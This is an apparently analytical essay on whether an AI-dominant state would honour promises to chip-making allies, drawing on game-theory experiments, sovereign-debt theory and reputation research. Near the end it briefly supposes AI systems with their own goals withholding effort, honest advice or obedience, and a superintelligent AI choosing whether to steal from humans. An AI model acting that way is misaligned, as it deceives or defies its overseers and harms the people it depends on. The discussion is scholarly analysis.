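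Counting both players, cooperation fell from 48% to 15%, which is a little under a third as much. The ratio is almost the same in Dal Bó's figures for round four, where 11% cooperated under a fixed ending and 35% under an open one.

Reuben and Suetens could also see each second player's whole plan. Of these plans, 44% were to defect whatever happened, and 33% were to repay cooperation only if the game was going to continue. They call the latter "reputation building", although only the other player was watching. Only 6% of plans were to repay cooperation in every round including the last, and fewer than 5% were to cooperate unconditionally. Reputation-building plans produced 57% of second players' cooperation.

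With Axelrod's payoffs, the allies in the running case get 3 if they supply chips in the last year and the leader pays, 0 if it doesn't pay, and 1 if they withhold the chips. Supplying is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above one in three. A leader drawn at random from Mao and colleagues' players would just meet this threshold, at 38%, but one drawn from Reuben and Suetens' second players, at 21%, would not. In the second case, the allies would do better to keep their chips, even though some leaders would have paid.

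### Traders who cannot rely on courts

Some businesses face a similar choice with much more money at stake. In *The Value of Relationships*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) studied Kenyan rose exporters that sell directly to foreign buyers under agreements that are hard to enforce. An exporter can usually sell the same roses at auction, so when auction prices peak, it could make a quick profit by letting its regular buyer down. Macchiavello and Morjaria used the profits that exporters passed up to calculate the minimum each relationship must have been worth to the exporter, and found that older relationships were worth more.

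Violence after Kenya's election in December 2007 kept workers away from many farms, and the affected exporters had to choose which buyers to supply. Deliveries held up better in relationships of middling age than in the newest or oldest ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria argue that a new relationship isn't worth much yet, while in an old one the buyer already knows how reliable the exporter is, so a special effort proves little. An AI leader may therefore not try hardest to keep its promises to its oldest allies.

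The violence changed what exporters could deliver, but evidence on what happens when a party finds an alternative is more relevant to an AI leader. McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, studied private firms that could not rely on courts to collect debts. Firms were more willing to sell on credit to customers who would have trouble finding another supplier. Those customers had a low w in the formula, so they had more to lose by not paying.

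A better outside option can make informal agreements harder to sustain. Coffee mills and farmers in Rwanda rely on agreements in which one side provides something first and the other repays it later, for instance at harvest. A second study by Macchiavello and Morjaria, *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (2021), found fewer of these agreements where mills had more competitors nearby. A farmer with several mills to choose from is more tempted to take a loan from one and sell the coffee to another. To check that competition was the cause, Macchiavello and Morjaria used an engineering model of where mills could best be built, which predicts competition without depending on how well local farmers and mills get on. They found that competition left farmers worse off, even though it gave them more mills to sell to.

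Suppliers in Vietnam gave less credit and mills in Rwanda made fewer agreements because they could see who had other options. Neither country's evidence consists mainly of broken promises. If an AI leader's partners behave the same way, the first sign of a rise in w may be that they offer fewer deals.

### Language models and the shadow of the future

Companies already use AI systems to negotiate and buy things, and a government might one day use them to help decide whether to honour an agreement. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 therefore tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on the same games. Behaviour varies far more between models than the human averages would suggest.

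Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs, alongside simple programs such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. They told each model the chance that the game would end after each round and asked it to maximise its score:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
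|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved almost exactly as the threshold implies, since δ is above 0.5 in the first two rows and only 0.25 in the last. OpenAI's model became more cooperative when cooperation was no longer to its advantage. Each tournament gave successful players more copies in the next stage. When the chance of ending was 75%, Gemini went from 2 of the 24 places to 16, while the OpenAI model had disappeared by the third stage. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the changing mix of opponents also affects the cooperation rates.

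Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models a version of Dal Bó's experiment. On average, the models cooperated 33% of the time when there was no chance of another round, and 38% of the time when the chance was either 1/2 or 3/4. People cooperated 9%, 27% and 38% of the time under the same three conditions. Claude 3.5 cooperated almost every time and DeepSeek-R1 almost never, whatever the chance of another round. The models also cooperated twice as often when the instructions described a zero chance of continuing as when they described a game of exactly one round, although the two games are the same.

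Some later models seem to take more account of the future. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), AI agents decided whether to help others at a cost to themselves, with the discount factor set at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. Most models helped more often as the discount factor rose, especially those designed to reason at length before answering. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a fairly large model cooperated more in open-ended games than in fixed ones, while smaller models played the same way in both. None of the models worked backwards from the last round. The large one seems to have recognised the type of game and recalled a suitable strategy. Cooperation can also last when the instructions don't mention an ending. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), it stayed between 89% and 95% through all 15 rounds.

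Models differ most clearly when they know which round is the last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including in ten-round games. Three of Anthropic's Claude models still cooperated 56% to 59% of the time in round ten, well above the 10% to 20% typical of people. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all.

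Claude's behaviour might reflect a trained preference for fairness, or these models might just not apply backward induction to such games. Affonso's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The leading models also played each fixed opponent only once per game, so their exact percentages are uncertain. A company's next model may behave quite differently from its last. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% to under 2% over successive versions, while among Google's it rose from 8% to 57%.

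Partners should therefore draw little reassurance from a leader's current AI adviser cooperating to the end. The leader chooses which model to use and what to ask it to maximise. If the leader wanted advice on when to stop keeping its promises, it could choose a model that would give that advice.

### From students and traders to a dominant state

States, too, are probably less likely to keep promises when they expect fewer future dealings. The effect appears among students, online workers, exporters and farmers, and it fits the alliance data, in which gaining a new ally made states more likely to abandon an old one. An AI leader would be unusual if losing future dealings had no effect on whether it kept its promises.

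The amount of cooperation that survives in experiments is much harder to generalize to an AI leader. In Dal Bó's experiment, a player who resisted betraying a cooperative partner gave up 12.5 or 17.5 cents. Someone might do that out of decency, or to avoid thinking about the choice. A leader that has promised its allies a third of its AI revenue would have to give up a very large sum every year, and its finance ministry would examine that decision closely. But the officials would be giving up public money, which may be easier than giving up their own.

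The endings in the laboratory also differ from the one the allies fear. An experiment ends the relationship for both players, while a leader that becomes self-sufficient still lives alongside partners who need it. Those partners can keep asking for their money, and the leader's own citizens may take their side. But the leader can also keep taking advantage of its partners, which no student in these experiments could do after the last round.

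The players also could not choose when the game ended. An AI leader can end its dependence on its partners sooner by building its own chip factories, and it may have stronger reasons to do so if it resents what it has promised them. The promise would then help bring about the independence that makes it unenforceable. None of the experiments above tests this.

The evidence from traders is more realistic in some ways, since their livelihoods depended on their choices. However, even where courts are weak, a rose exporter can't seize its buyer's warehouse, and other suppliers may hear about a Vietnamese customer who doesn't pay. Loans to foreign governments come closer to the leader's case, because a lender has trouble collecting from a state that refuses to pay. But those governments usually need to borrow again. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might need nothing from anyone, and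 neither laboratory nor field evidence includes an example of that.

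## Whether a dominant power still needs a good reputation

A natural reply to the collapse argument is that the leader must keep paying its chip-making allies even after it no longer needs them, because otherwise nobody else would trust it. Its citizens, its employees, every other government and any state that might one day catch up would see it stop paying. In the formula above, this loss of trust is part of c, the harm that follows a breach. Its size depends on what these observers conclude from the breach, and on whether the leader would be worse off without what they might then withhold.

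### Judging character and punishing cheats

Onlookers may treat a breach as information about the leader's character. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) gives the standard model for games with a known last round. In it, a player's reputation is the probability the other player assigns to its always playing tit for tat. A purely calculating leader can preserve its reputation by doing whatever a tit-for-tat player would do. If it ever defects on allies who have just cooperated, which a tit-for-tat player would never do, they learn that it is purely calculating, and both sides defect from then on.

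If the allies see a 10% chance that the leader is committed to tit for tat, and the payoffs are Axelrod's, a calculating leader will provably imitate tit for tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain, whether the whole game lasts 100 rounds or 1,000. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, so cooperation might last until much nearer the end. This can work even if the allies know that the leader is only calculating, provided the leader isn't sure that they know. The leader then keeps up the pretence, and the allies play along because they benefit too.

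Onlookers may also respond to a breach by punishing the leader. A country that would profit from selling to the leader might refuse because it has agreed with others to shun anyone who cheats. The sanctioners' dilemma applies here too, since each country would rather leave the shunning to others. The dilemma doesn't arise when countries are merely wary, because a country that expects to be cheated will protect itself whatever the others do.

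How wary onlookers become after the leader breaks a promise depends on why they think it did so. Suppose the leader stops paying its chip-making allies the year after its own factories open, but still keeps every promise to the countries where its undersea cables land. Those countries learn that the leader keeps its promises to partners it needs, which they probably assumed already. The breach gives them new reason to doubt only the promises that come due after the leader stops needing those countries too.

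Wariness must also lead to a loss for the leader. Let v be the yearly value to the leader of an audience's cooperation, beyond what it could get elsewhere, and let p be the amount by which a breach raises the chance that this audience withdraws. The expected yearly loss is p × v, summed over all audiences. If a breach makes 150 governments certain that the leader is dishonest and they all withdraw, but none provided anything the leader would miss, the total is 150 × 1 × 0 = 0. If v is 20 for the leader's engineers, and a breach makes them 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the loss is 2 a year. With δ at 0.9, the threat of that loss alone would be enough to keep the leader paying its allies up to 1.8 a year.

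In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a player also protects its reputation only because the other side's cooperation will be valuable in later rounds. A leader that did as well under mutual defection as under mutual cooperation would have no reason to keep pretending that it was inclined to cooperate.

### Why a debtor that can save has no reason to repay

Economists have studied this problem most closely in loans to foreign governments. In 1981, Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz suggested that governments repay because a defaulter could never borrow again and would have no way to get through bad years. In *Sovereign Debt* (1988), Bulow and Rogoff proved that this threat fails if the government can save or insure itself abroad.

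A simple case shows how the argument works. Suppose lenders will let a country owe at most 100, at 5% interest, and it already owes that much. A good year is coming, then a bad one:

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Country honours the loan | pays 5 in interest and repays 20 | borrows 20 again and pays 4 in interest, so it receives 16 |
| Country defaults and saves | puts 20 in a foreign account | withdraws 21 |
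| Gain from defaulting | 5 | 5 |

After the bad year, the honest country owes 100 again, while the defaulter owes nothing and has an empty account. The defaulter can repeat this for ever. It has the same cushion in every bad year and is 5 better off every year. The debt must have an upper limit, because nobody can owe more than their future income is worth. Once a country's debt reaches that limit, its lenders can't help it more than its own savings could.

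In the full proof, the limit can grow with the country's income and bad years can arrive at random. The country then replaces its loans with insurance, paid for in advance, that pays out whenever its lenders would have helped. Bulow and Rogoff show that the country can always buy this insurance for less than the repayments would have cost. Lenders who foresee this won't lend. The proof assumes only that the country prefers more to less, so even a very patient country would default.

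In the terms used earlier, saving abroad raises w until it is at least as large as b. Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem adds c. If lenders can hurt a defaulter directly, for instance by seizing its goods, the country can borrow up to the expected present value of that harm, and a good record of repayment doesn't raise the limit. Bulow and Rogoff don't claim that reputation is useless in international relations generally. If a default would start a trade war, for example, fear of it could support some lending, but only as much as the trade war would cost.

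In this argument, the defaulter uses the money it owes to become independent of its creditors. An AI leader could similarly spend the share it owes its allies on factories to replace theirs.

### Three replies, and whether they help against an AI leader

Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, object to Bulow and Rogoff's assumption that a debtor can rely on its foreign bank to pay. In their own model, no court can force anyone to pay, including banks and insurers, and nobody can store goods for later. A debtor that defaults therefore needs a new lender. But when the new loan comes due, the old lender can offer to take the debtor back on better terms, and the debtor will then default on the new lender. The new lender foresees this and refuses to lend.

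Kletzer and Wright call this strategy "cheating the cheater" and mention that the medieval Maghribi traders used something like it. The punishment is also more believable than cutting a defaulter off forever, which both sides would soon want to undo. The old lender stops lending only until the borrower pays it enough to hand over all the gains from starting again, which can take a single period.

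Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe accept that the debtor can save, but add a second relationship that a default would damage. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009), in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, illustrate this with a government that deals with both lenders and workers. Neither group knows whether the government is "honest" and always pays, or "normal" and sometimes doesn't. If it defaults on its lenders, the workers conclude that it is normal and trust it less. A government that could use savings instead of loans therefore still has a reason to repay, because savings can't replace the workers' trust.

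Panizza and colleagues also describe Manuel Amador's reply. A party that may lose the next election has little reason to leave savings for its opponents to spend, so it never builds up the savings that would make default attractive. If it expects to return to power one day, it still wants the country to be able to borrow then, and it therefore repays.

Kletzer and Wright's reply is the least reassuring for an AI leader's partners. A debtor's savings are a claim on a foreign bank, which might refuse to honour it. A self-sufficient leader replaces its allies' chips with those from a factory on its own territory, which it can keep using without trusting anyone. Cheating the cheater would still work against a leader that had only switched foreign suppliers, as long as it had to trust the new ones. The model also depends on gains from exchange that go on for ever, which they do because the borrower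 always has another bad year ahead. Panizza and colleagues note that a country which borrows only to build up its capital will one day have enough. Its creditors can foresee that day, so the lending unravels. The allies are closer to the position of these creditors.

Amador's argument suggests that the leader could take longer to become independent of its partners. A government facing an election in two years may not want to fund chip factories that take ten years to pay off. But if one government builds them anyway, every later government inherits them.

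Cole and Kehoe's reply holds up best because it doesn't require the leader to need its allies. The leader must still need some other party that is unsure of the leader's character and learns about it from how the leader treats its allies. A leader that is self-sufficient in chips could still need such a party, but one that is self-sufficient in everything would not.

Bulow and Rogoff assume that the debtor is a small country that can choose among many competing lenders, so it loses almost nothing by leaving one of them. They grant that where switching lenders is costly, reputation can support a debt up to the cost of switching. Their assumption fits the running case badly until the factories are ready, because a leader that can get advanced chips from only one country could lose an enormous amount by leaving that supplier.

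### Whether states' reputations matter in practice

Later evidence suggests that a government's repayment record affects its ability to borrow, which it wouldn't if Bulow and Rogoff were entirely right. They had cited historical studies that seemed to show no effect. Tomz and Wright (2012), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, report data that the political scientist Michael Tomz collected on 30 governments borrowing in 1872. Recent defaulters paid more than 25% interest, new borrowers and countries with older defaults paid more than 8%, and countries with good records paid about 5.5%. In modern times, the average defaulter has paid 3 to 4 percentage points more than other borrowers.

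Lenders seem to be protecting themselves rather than punishing defaulters. If they charged defaulters extra as a penalty, they would earn unusually high returns on those loans, but studies covering 1850 to 1983 and 1970 to 2000 found no such returns. Lenders also appear to care why a country defaulted. By one measure, half of all defaulters took more than seven years after the default ended to regain normal access to credit, but half of those that had suffered a natural disaster regained it within three. One study also found that defaults reduced trade more with countries that had lent nothing than with creditors, which is further evidence against punishment.

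Military force doesn't explain debt repayment well either. Tomz found that investors lent to countries they had no chance of coercing, and that debtors repaid militarily strong creditors no more often than weak ones. That suggests reputation can protect a weak partner, at least while the borrower expects to want more loans.

Economists haven't settled the matter. In 2022 Rogoff still judged that reputation models of debt had "limited practical relevance" (quoted in Bolton et al., 2023, *Sovereign Debt Puzzles*). Eberhardt, in *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, compared explanations for default using data on developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2015, and found that reputation and spillovers between countries mattered most. The evidence for punishment was less convincing.

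Political scientists have had a parallel argument about war. They mostly study reputation for resolve, a state's perceived willingness to risk fighting. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, examined crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation isn't worth fighting for. He offers a psychological explanation, that leaders attribute an adversary's backing down to the circumstances and so don't expect it to back down next time. Press, in *The Credibility of Power*, studied German decisions during the appeasement crises of the 1930s. He argues that German leaders judged British and French threats by those countries' power and interests rather than their past conduct.

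Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that past conduct is one way leaders learn about interests. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already drawn their conclusions and no longer mention the conduct behind them. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had avoided force over colonial questions ever since Suez in 1956. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would find no sign of this reasoning. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore tested whether states that back down face more disputes later, and found that they do. The effect persisted when leaders changed and included challenges from states that had only watched, but there were signs that it was weaker when the later dispute concerned a different kind of issue.

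Opinion has since moved towards Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's view. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a later review of the field, describes recent books as an important step towards consensus that reputation matters. The sceptics' evidence also applies less directly to broken promises than to threats. Mercer thinks that leaders attribute an act to character when they dislike it, and the allies would strongly dislike a refusal to pay.

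Press's view would also be bad for the allies. If onlookers judge a state by its present power and interests, breaking a promise won't damage the leader's standing, because onlookers already expected it to act on its interests. A long record of keeping promises won't reassure anyone either once the leader's interests have changed.

### Audiences that might remain

Citizens can withhold votes, taxes and work, and in a democracy they can remove the government. Panizza and colleagues find more support for the view that governments repay to avoid the domestic costs of default than for the view that they fear foreign sanctions or the loss of credit. So citizens may well be the audience that matters most, but they don't always want their government to pay foreigners. Tomz and Wright describe a survey from Argentina's debt crisis of 2001 and 2002, in which people who placed a high value on future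 foreign capital were much more likely to favour repayment, while poor and unemployed people were less likely to. When Iceland held a referendum on repaying foreign debts in 2011, people who had large investments or would suffer from higher borrowing costs voted to pay, while the unemployed voted to default.

In both countries, support for paying foreigners came largely from people who stood to gain from it. If an AI leader's economy no longer needs foreign capital or foreign chips, fewer of its citizens will have that reason to insist on payment. Some might still insist because they think it is right.

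A default on allies may also make citizens worry that they are next, but the government can give them some assurance that they aren't. Between the world wars, Germany paid British holders of its bonds in full but Americans only in part, and its agents stamped each bond to show where the owner lived. A leader could likewise stop paying its allies but keep paying pensions. Citizens may also have less leverage if the government can raise most of its revenue from a few AI companies and run its services with few workers. A strike or a tax revolt would then hurt the government less, though an election could still hurt it.

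Employees resemble the workers in Cole and Kehoe's story. They can leave, join a rival, work less hard or tell the press what they know. Many employees of AI companies take part of their pay in shares or later bonuses, so, like the allies, they do their part before the company does its own. An engineer who sees the company cheat a supplier might reasonably doubt that the bonus will be paid. It is uncertain how much people judge one relationship by what happens in another. Tomz and Wright thought the idea plausible but found that few researchers had tested it. Employees' leverage also depends on the company needing them, and it will fall if AI systems take over more of the research.

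Other weak states can refuse to host data centres, vote against the leader in international organisations, or stay out of its next agreement. Writing in War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that countries which keep their alliance commitments are more sought after as partners and get better terms. If a leader cheats its chip-making allies, new partners might therefore demand payment in advance. That could cripple a poor state, but a very rich leader could pay and still get the cooperation, losing only the convenience of paying later. Advance payment wouldn't be enough for every agreement, though. If the leader wanted other states to give up their own AI weapons in return for a promise of protection, those states would have to believe the promise.

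A later rival might remember how the leader behaved when nobody could stop it, and refuse to sign an arms agreement or treat the leader harshly once their positions were reversed. The less likely the leader is to lose its lead, the weaker this threat is. Suppose the leader has a 2% chance each year of losing its lead, and a rival's distrust would then cause it a one-time loss of 50. With δ at 0.9, the threat gives the leader reason to make a yearly payment of at most 0.9 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.9. If the leader believes its lead is permanent, the threat gives it no reason to pay. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might also use that advantage to prevent any rival from appearing.

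The damage from a broken promise also fades with time. Tomz and Wright report that defaults in the 1930s raised borrowing costs after 1970 by only about 0.2 percentage points. And a rival that later became dominant might treat an honest former leader no better than a dishonest one, since it wouldn't need either.

The leader may depend more on its own AI systems than on any foreign government. If those systems had goals of their own, they could withhold effort, honest advice or obedience. If the leader had made them promises, such as not to delete them, they would have a stake in its reliability. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how advanced AI systems might judge one another's honesty. If such systems are too complex to inspect directly, they might have to rely partly on each other's history and on small inconsistencies in behaviour. An AI system judging a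 government might have to do the same, and that history would include any broken promise to the allies.

However, the leader may be able to choose what its AI systems learn about that history, and to retrain or replace any that object. Systems it controls that completely could not withhold their cooperation, so it would need to earn the trust only of systems it could not fully control. Those systems might not care whether a chip-making country was ever paid.

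## Which forms of dependence could outlast an AI lead

Losing other people's trust hurts an AI leader only if those people have something it still wants. In the enforcement formula, the threat of nuclear retaliation adds to c, and control of a chip chokepoint adds to b − w. A leader might also still need foreign factories, expert know-how, export markets, human workers or people's consent to its rule. How long it needs them depends largely on how quickly AI moves from solving problems on computers to making things. An intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research, could end before the leader had built the factories to match.

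### Factories and raw materials

Replacing a foreign chip factory takes years today. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that its first Arizona factory is raising output after five years of construction. Equipment was due to start arriving at the second in late 2026 and at the third in September 2027. TSMC has since raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, for 12 chipmaking and packaging plants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The ground-breaking for another Arizona factory was planned for 4 December, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion*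 (2026).

Even so, the United States will probably need Taiwan's factories for years. TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC expected to make about 30% of its most advanced chips in America after completing an earlier $165 billion plan. In IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026), the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming put the share at under 15% by 2029. Both figures predate the latest expansion, but if a plant begun in late 2026 took as long as the first American one, it would start producing in about 2031.

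Chips are only one example. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that no country can make every essential product by itself. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned. A leader could avoid most of that setback by becoming independent gradually, so that its output kept growing, but more slowly. If its economy were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the lost output.

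The damage from a break therefore depends on how fast the leader can build. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates this from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If AI could do all human cognitive work and operate robots, a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year. But growth would start slowly, because few such robots exist and the machines that make them are scarce. Total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double after about four years, and again two years later.

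Binder assumes no new technology, so the real pace could be quicker. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for output doubling every week, with AI directing human workers at first and machines later copying themselves. A leader also doesn't have to double its whole economy to replace one ally's factory. On Binder's figures, allies with good factories might have leverage for several years after AI could do most human work, but this might shrink to a few months if output doubled every week.

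Raw materials offer less protection than factories. Binder finds that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, and since mining is only about 1% of output, even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Oil would run short, but a leader could switch to other fuels, solar panels or nuclear power. A country with the only good deposit of some mineral could therefore raise the price only until the leader found a substitute or opened a poorer mine at home.

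A country must also be able to refuse to sell its resources, or the leader could need them without needing the country's cooperation. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a country far behind in AI might have no say if the leader wanted its land or natural resources.

### Expert know-how

Factories are hard to copy partly because much of the knowledge needed to run them has never been written down, so an AI system couldn't learn it from published papers. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, expects Taiwan to make most advanced chips for the foreseeable future because it has a cluster of specialist firms and a skilled workforce.

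Leicht thinks such knowledge could become more valuable as AI improves. In one example, an AI model working with a robot factory suggests a change to a component, skilled workers adjust the production line, sensors record what happens, and the model tries again. Leicht suspects that a factory able to do this is almost as hard to build as the AI.

However, the AI also learns how the factory works from each of those cycles. Once the AI knows enough, the leader could build a copy of the factory at home, so the ally might be helping the leader to replace it. This would take longer than an intelligence explosion in software, because the AI would have to wait for physical machines to make and test parts, but it might still take only months or a few years.

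The leader could also buy the know-how, even before an intelligence explosion. Leicht warns that American investors may see how valuable foreign manufacturers will become before the owners do. A family that thinks its firm is worth a few hundred million dollars would probably sell it for a few billion. Leicht therefore wants governments to screen such purchases. Leicht also wants them to help make factories easy for AI to work with, since AI companies may otherwise find it simpler to rebuild the factories in the United States.

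### Export markets and the inputs AI works with

AI companies depend on customers, many of them abroad. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Trump White House describes technology exports as a route to global dominance. American companies would lose a great deal of revenue if the administration stopped them from selling AI abroad, and Forethought, in its study of whether one country could outgrow the world, says Chinese companies might take their place. So for now, allies can pressure the leader by threatening to buy elsewhere.

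But the allies need the leader's market too. North America provided 76% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce. If Taiwan stopped selling chips to American companies, its leading chipmaker would lose most of its revenue, which makes a threat to do so harder to believe.

In the long run, foreign sales are worth only what the leader can buy with the money. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht expects countries without frontier AI to go on exporting goods such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits, but for a shrinking share of a growing world economy. Forethought, in a 2026 newsletter on how countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could avoid being left behind, imagines the United States producing 99% of world output. Everyone else would then have 1% to spend. If they spent half of it on American goods, those sales would equal only about half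 a percent of American output.

The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. To reach 99%, its economy would have to double about eight more times than the rest of the world's. Even if other countries barely grew, this would take roughly a decade at one doubling a year after a slow start.

The same newsletter gives a reason to think they would grow. AI creates economic value only in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labour, expert know-how, relationships with suppliers and trusted brands. Economists call these complementary inputs. Forethought argues that a significant fraction of AI's surplus, the value it creates beyond its costs, would go to people outside the United States if two conditions hold:

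1. AI companies don't capture most of the surplus. They might not, because producers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small fraction of the value, and because rival AI companies may undercut each other.
2. Most of the surplus arises outside the United States. It might, because most of the complementary inputs are there.

Forethought's earlier study describes how this might work in Germany. American AI would show German workers how to use Germany's existing factories to build better machines, including robots. Those robots would build more robots in Germany, so production might stay spread around the world even after it no longer needed people. But American companies could keep most of the profit if one of them had a monopoly on the best AI, or if they gradually bought the factories.

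Foreign owners also need continued access to the best AI. Forethought doesn't assume they would keep it, and suggests ways to secure it, from hosting data centres to kill switches.

Suppose AI creates a surplus of 60 a year in factories outside the leading country. If competition limits AI companies to 20% of it, foreign owners keep 48. If a monopoly takes 80%, they keep 12. Either way, they get their money through ordinary sales, so they don't have to trust a promise to share.

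However, the competition that makes allies richer also reduces their leverage over the leader. If trade stopped, the leader would lose 12 a year in the competitive case and 48 under the monopoly. With δ at 0.9, the threat of those losses could enforce promises of at most 10.8 and 43.2. Allies who do well in the market need a promise less, but they also have more to lose if the leader cuts off their access to AI. In the competitive case, they would lose four times as much as the leader.

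### Human labour and comparative advantage

Comparative advantage could keep people useful even to a leader whose AI is better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein base their doubt that every superintelligent system would stop needing humans on this idea. The principle is sound, but it is little help in estimating how large the gains from trade will be.

Suppose the leader has 1,000 hours of machine time a year. In one hour it can produce either 10 units of research or 10 components, and it needs 500 components. An ally has 100 hours of labour, each of which can produce 1 unit of research or 5 components. The leader is better at both tasks. But to make its own components, it must give up 50 hours, in which it could have produced 500 units of research. The ally gives up only 100 units of research to make the same 500 components, so both gain at any price between 100 and 500. Suppose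 they agree on 200, and that AI later makes the leader 100 times as productive at both tasks:

| Units of research a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes its own components | 9,500 | 999,500 |
| Leader buys them from the ally for 200 | 9,800 | 999,800 |
| Leader's gain from trade | 300 | 300 |
| 30% of the leader's research when it trades | 2,940 | 299,940 |

The gain doesn't shrink, because the leader would still have to give up 500 units of research to make 500 components. With δ at 0.9, it would keep a promise worth up to 270 units a year on top of the price. But if it had promised its allies 30% of its research, it would now owe more than 1,000 times that limit. Trade could continue for decades while the leader kept nearly all the research it had promised to share.

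In practice, shipping, delays and the risk of spying could easily outweigh even the 300. The leader might then stop trading with allies it had once needed for everything, simply because trade was no longer worth the trouble.

The argument from comparative advantage also depends on the leader being unable to add computing power easily. Mohseni discusses the economics writer Noah Smith's argument that people may keep well-paid jobs because the total amount of AI is limited. Smith grants an exception: if energy can be turned into more computing power, it might make economic sense to starve people and use the energy for AI. Mohseni replies that what people contribute must still be worth more than the resources they need.

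Mohseni identifies two developments that would end AI's dependence on human labour: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for people kept appearing, the dependence might never end. But a few tasks that only people can do wouldn't protect foreign workers for long, because the leader has workers of its own. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. After a slow first doubling, that growth would take another three or four years, with production doubling each year. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

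Mohseni uses the common example of horses to show that even a very long partnership between unequal partners can end once the stronger one has a substitute. Horses were still good at pulling ploughs when tractors arrived, but American farmers stopped keeping most of them.

### Consent to rule

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Binder argues that this need has helped keep them accountable, and that rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their citizens. A fully automated economy could let any government do the same. Such a government could also produce weapons without defence workers and fight with far fewer soldiers.

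The same applies to a leader that wants to control foreign territory. An occupying power normally needs local officials, police and informants, who can obstruct it by working slowly or ignoring violations. AI could replace many officials soon after an intelligence explosion, since their work is mostly cognitive. Replacing the police would take longer because that requires robots, but Binder expects annual robot production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years of AI being able to do human work.

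Even a leader that can force people to obey can't force them to consent willingly. Its need for their consent might therefore outlast every other dependence, but only if it cares about having that consent. One such leader would be one that shares Patell and Guest's view that ruling as a hated tyrant would be unattractive.

It also wouldn't necessarily help the allies in the running case. A leader could win the approval of billions of people by giving them cheap medicine and high incomes, and still refuse to pay a few chip-making countries what it owed them. Most people might never hear about the debt, and some might be glad to have the money spent on them instead.

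### Why a much stronger party might still hold back

A leader that could take whatever it wanted might still leave others enough to keep producing. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) shows when a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people would do this. (This is the economist Henry Thompson, not the reviewer of Guzman's theory.) In the model, people produce zinc, which the AI wants, and are too weak to punish it for stealing.

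Suppose there are other AI systems nearby, equally strong, and one of them would take less. If the local AI steals everything, it gets S that year. People then flee to the rival and take some of their productive capacity with them, so the AI gets only s in each later year. If it skims, taking less so that people stay, it gets T every year. Skimming for ever is worth

T/(1 − δ),

and stealing is worth

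S + δs/(1 − δ).

The AI skims if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, and therefore

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the condition becomes 80δ ≥ 40, so δ must be at least 0.5. Compared with skimming, stealing gains the AI 40 once and loses it 40 in every later year. With δ at 0.9, skimming is worth 600 and stealing 280.

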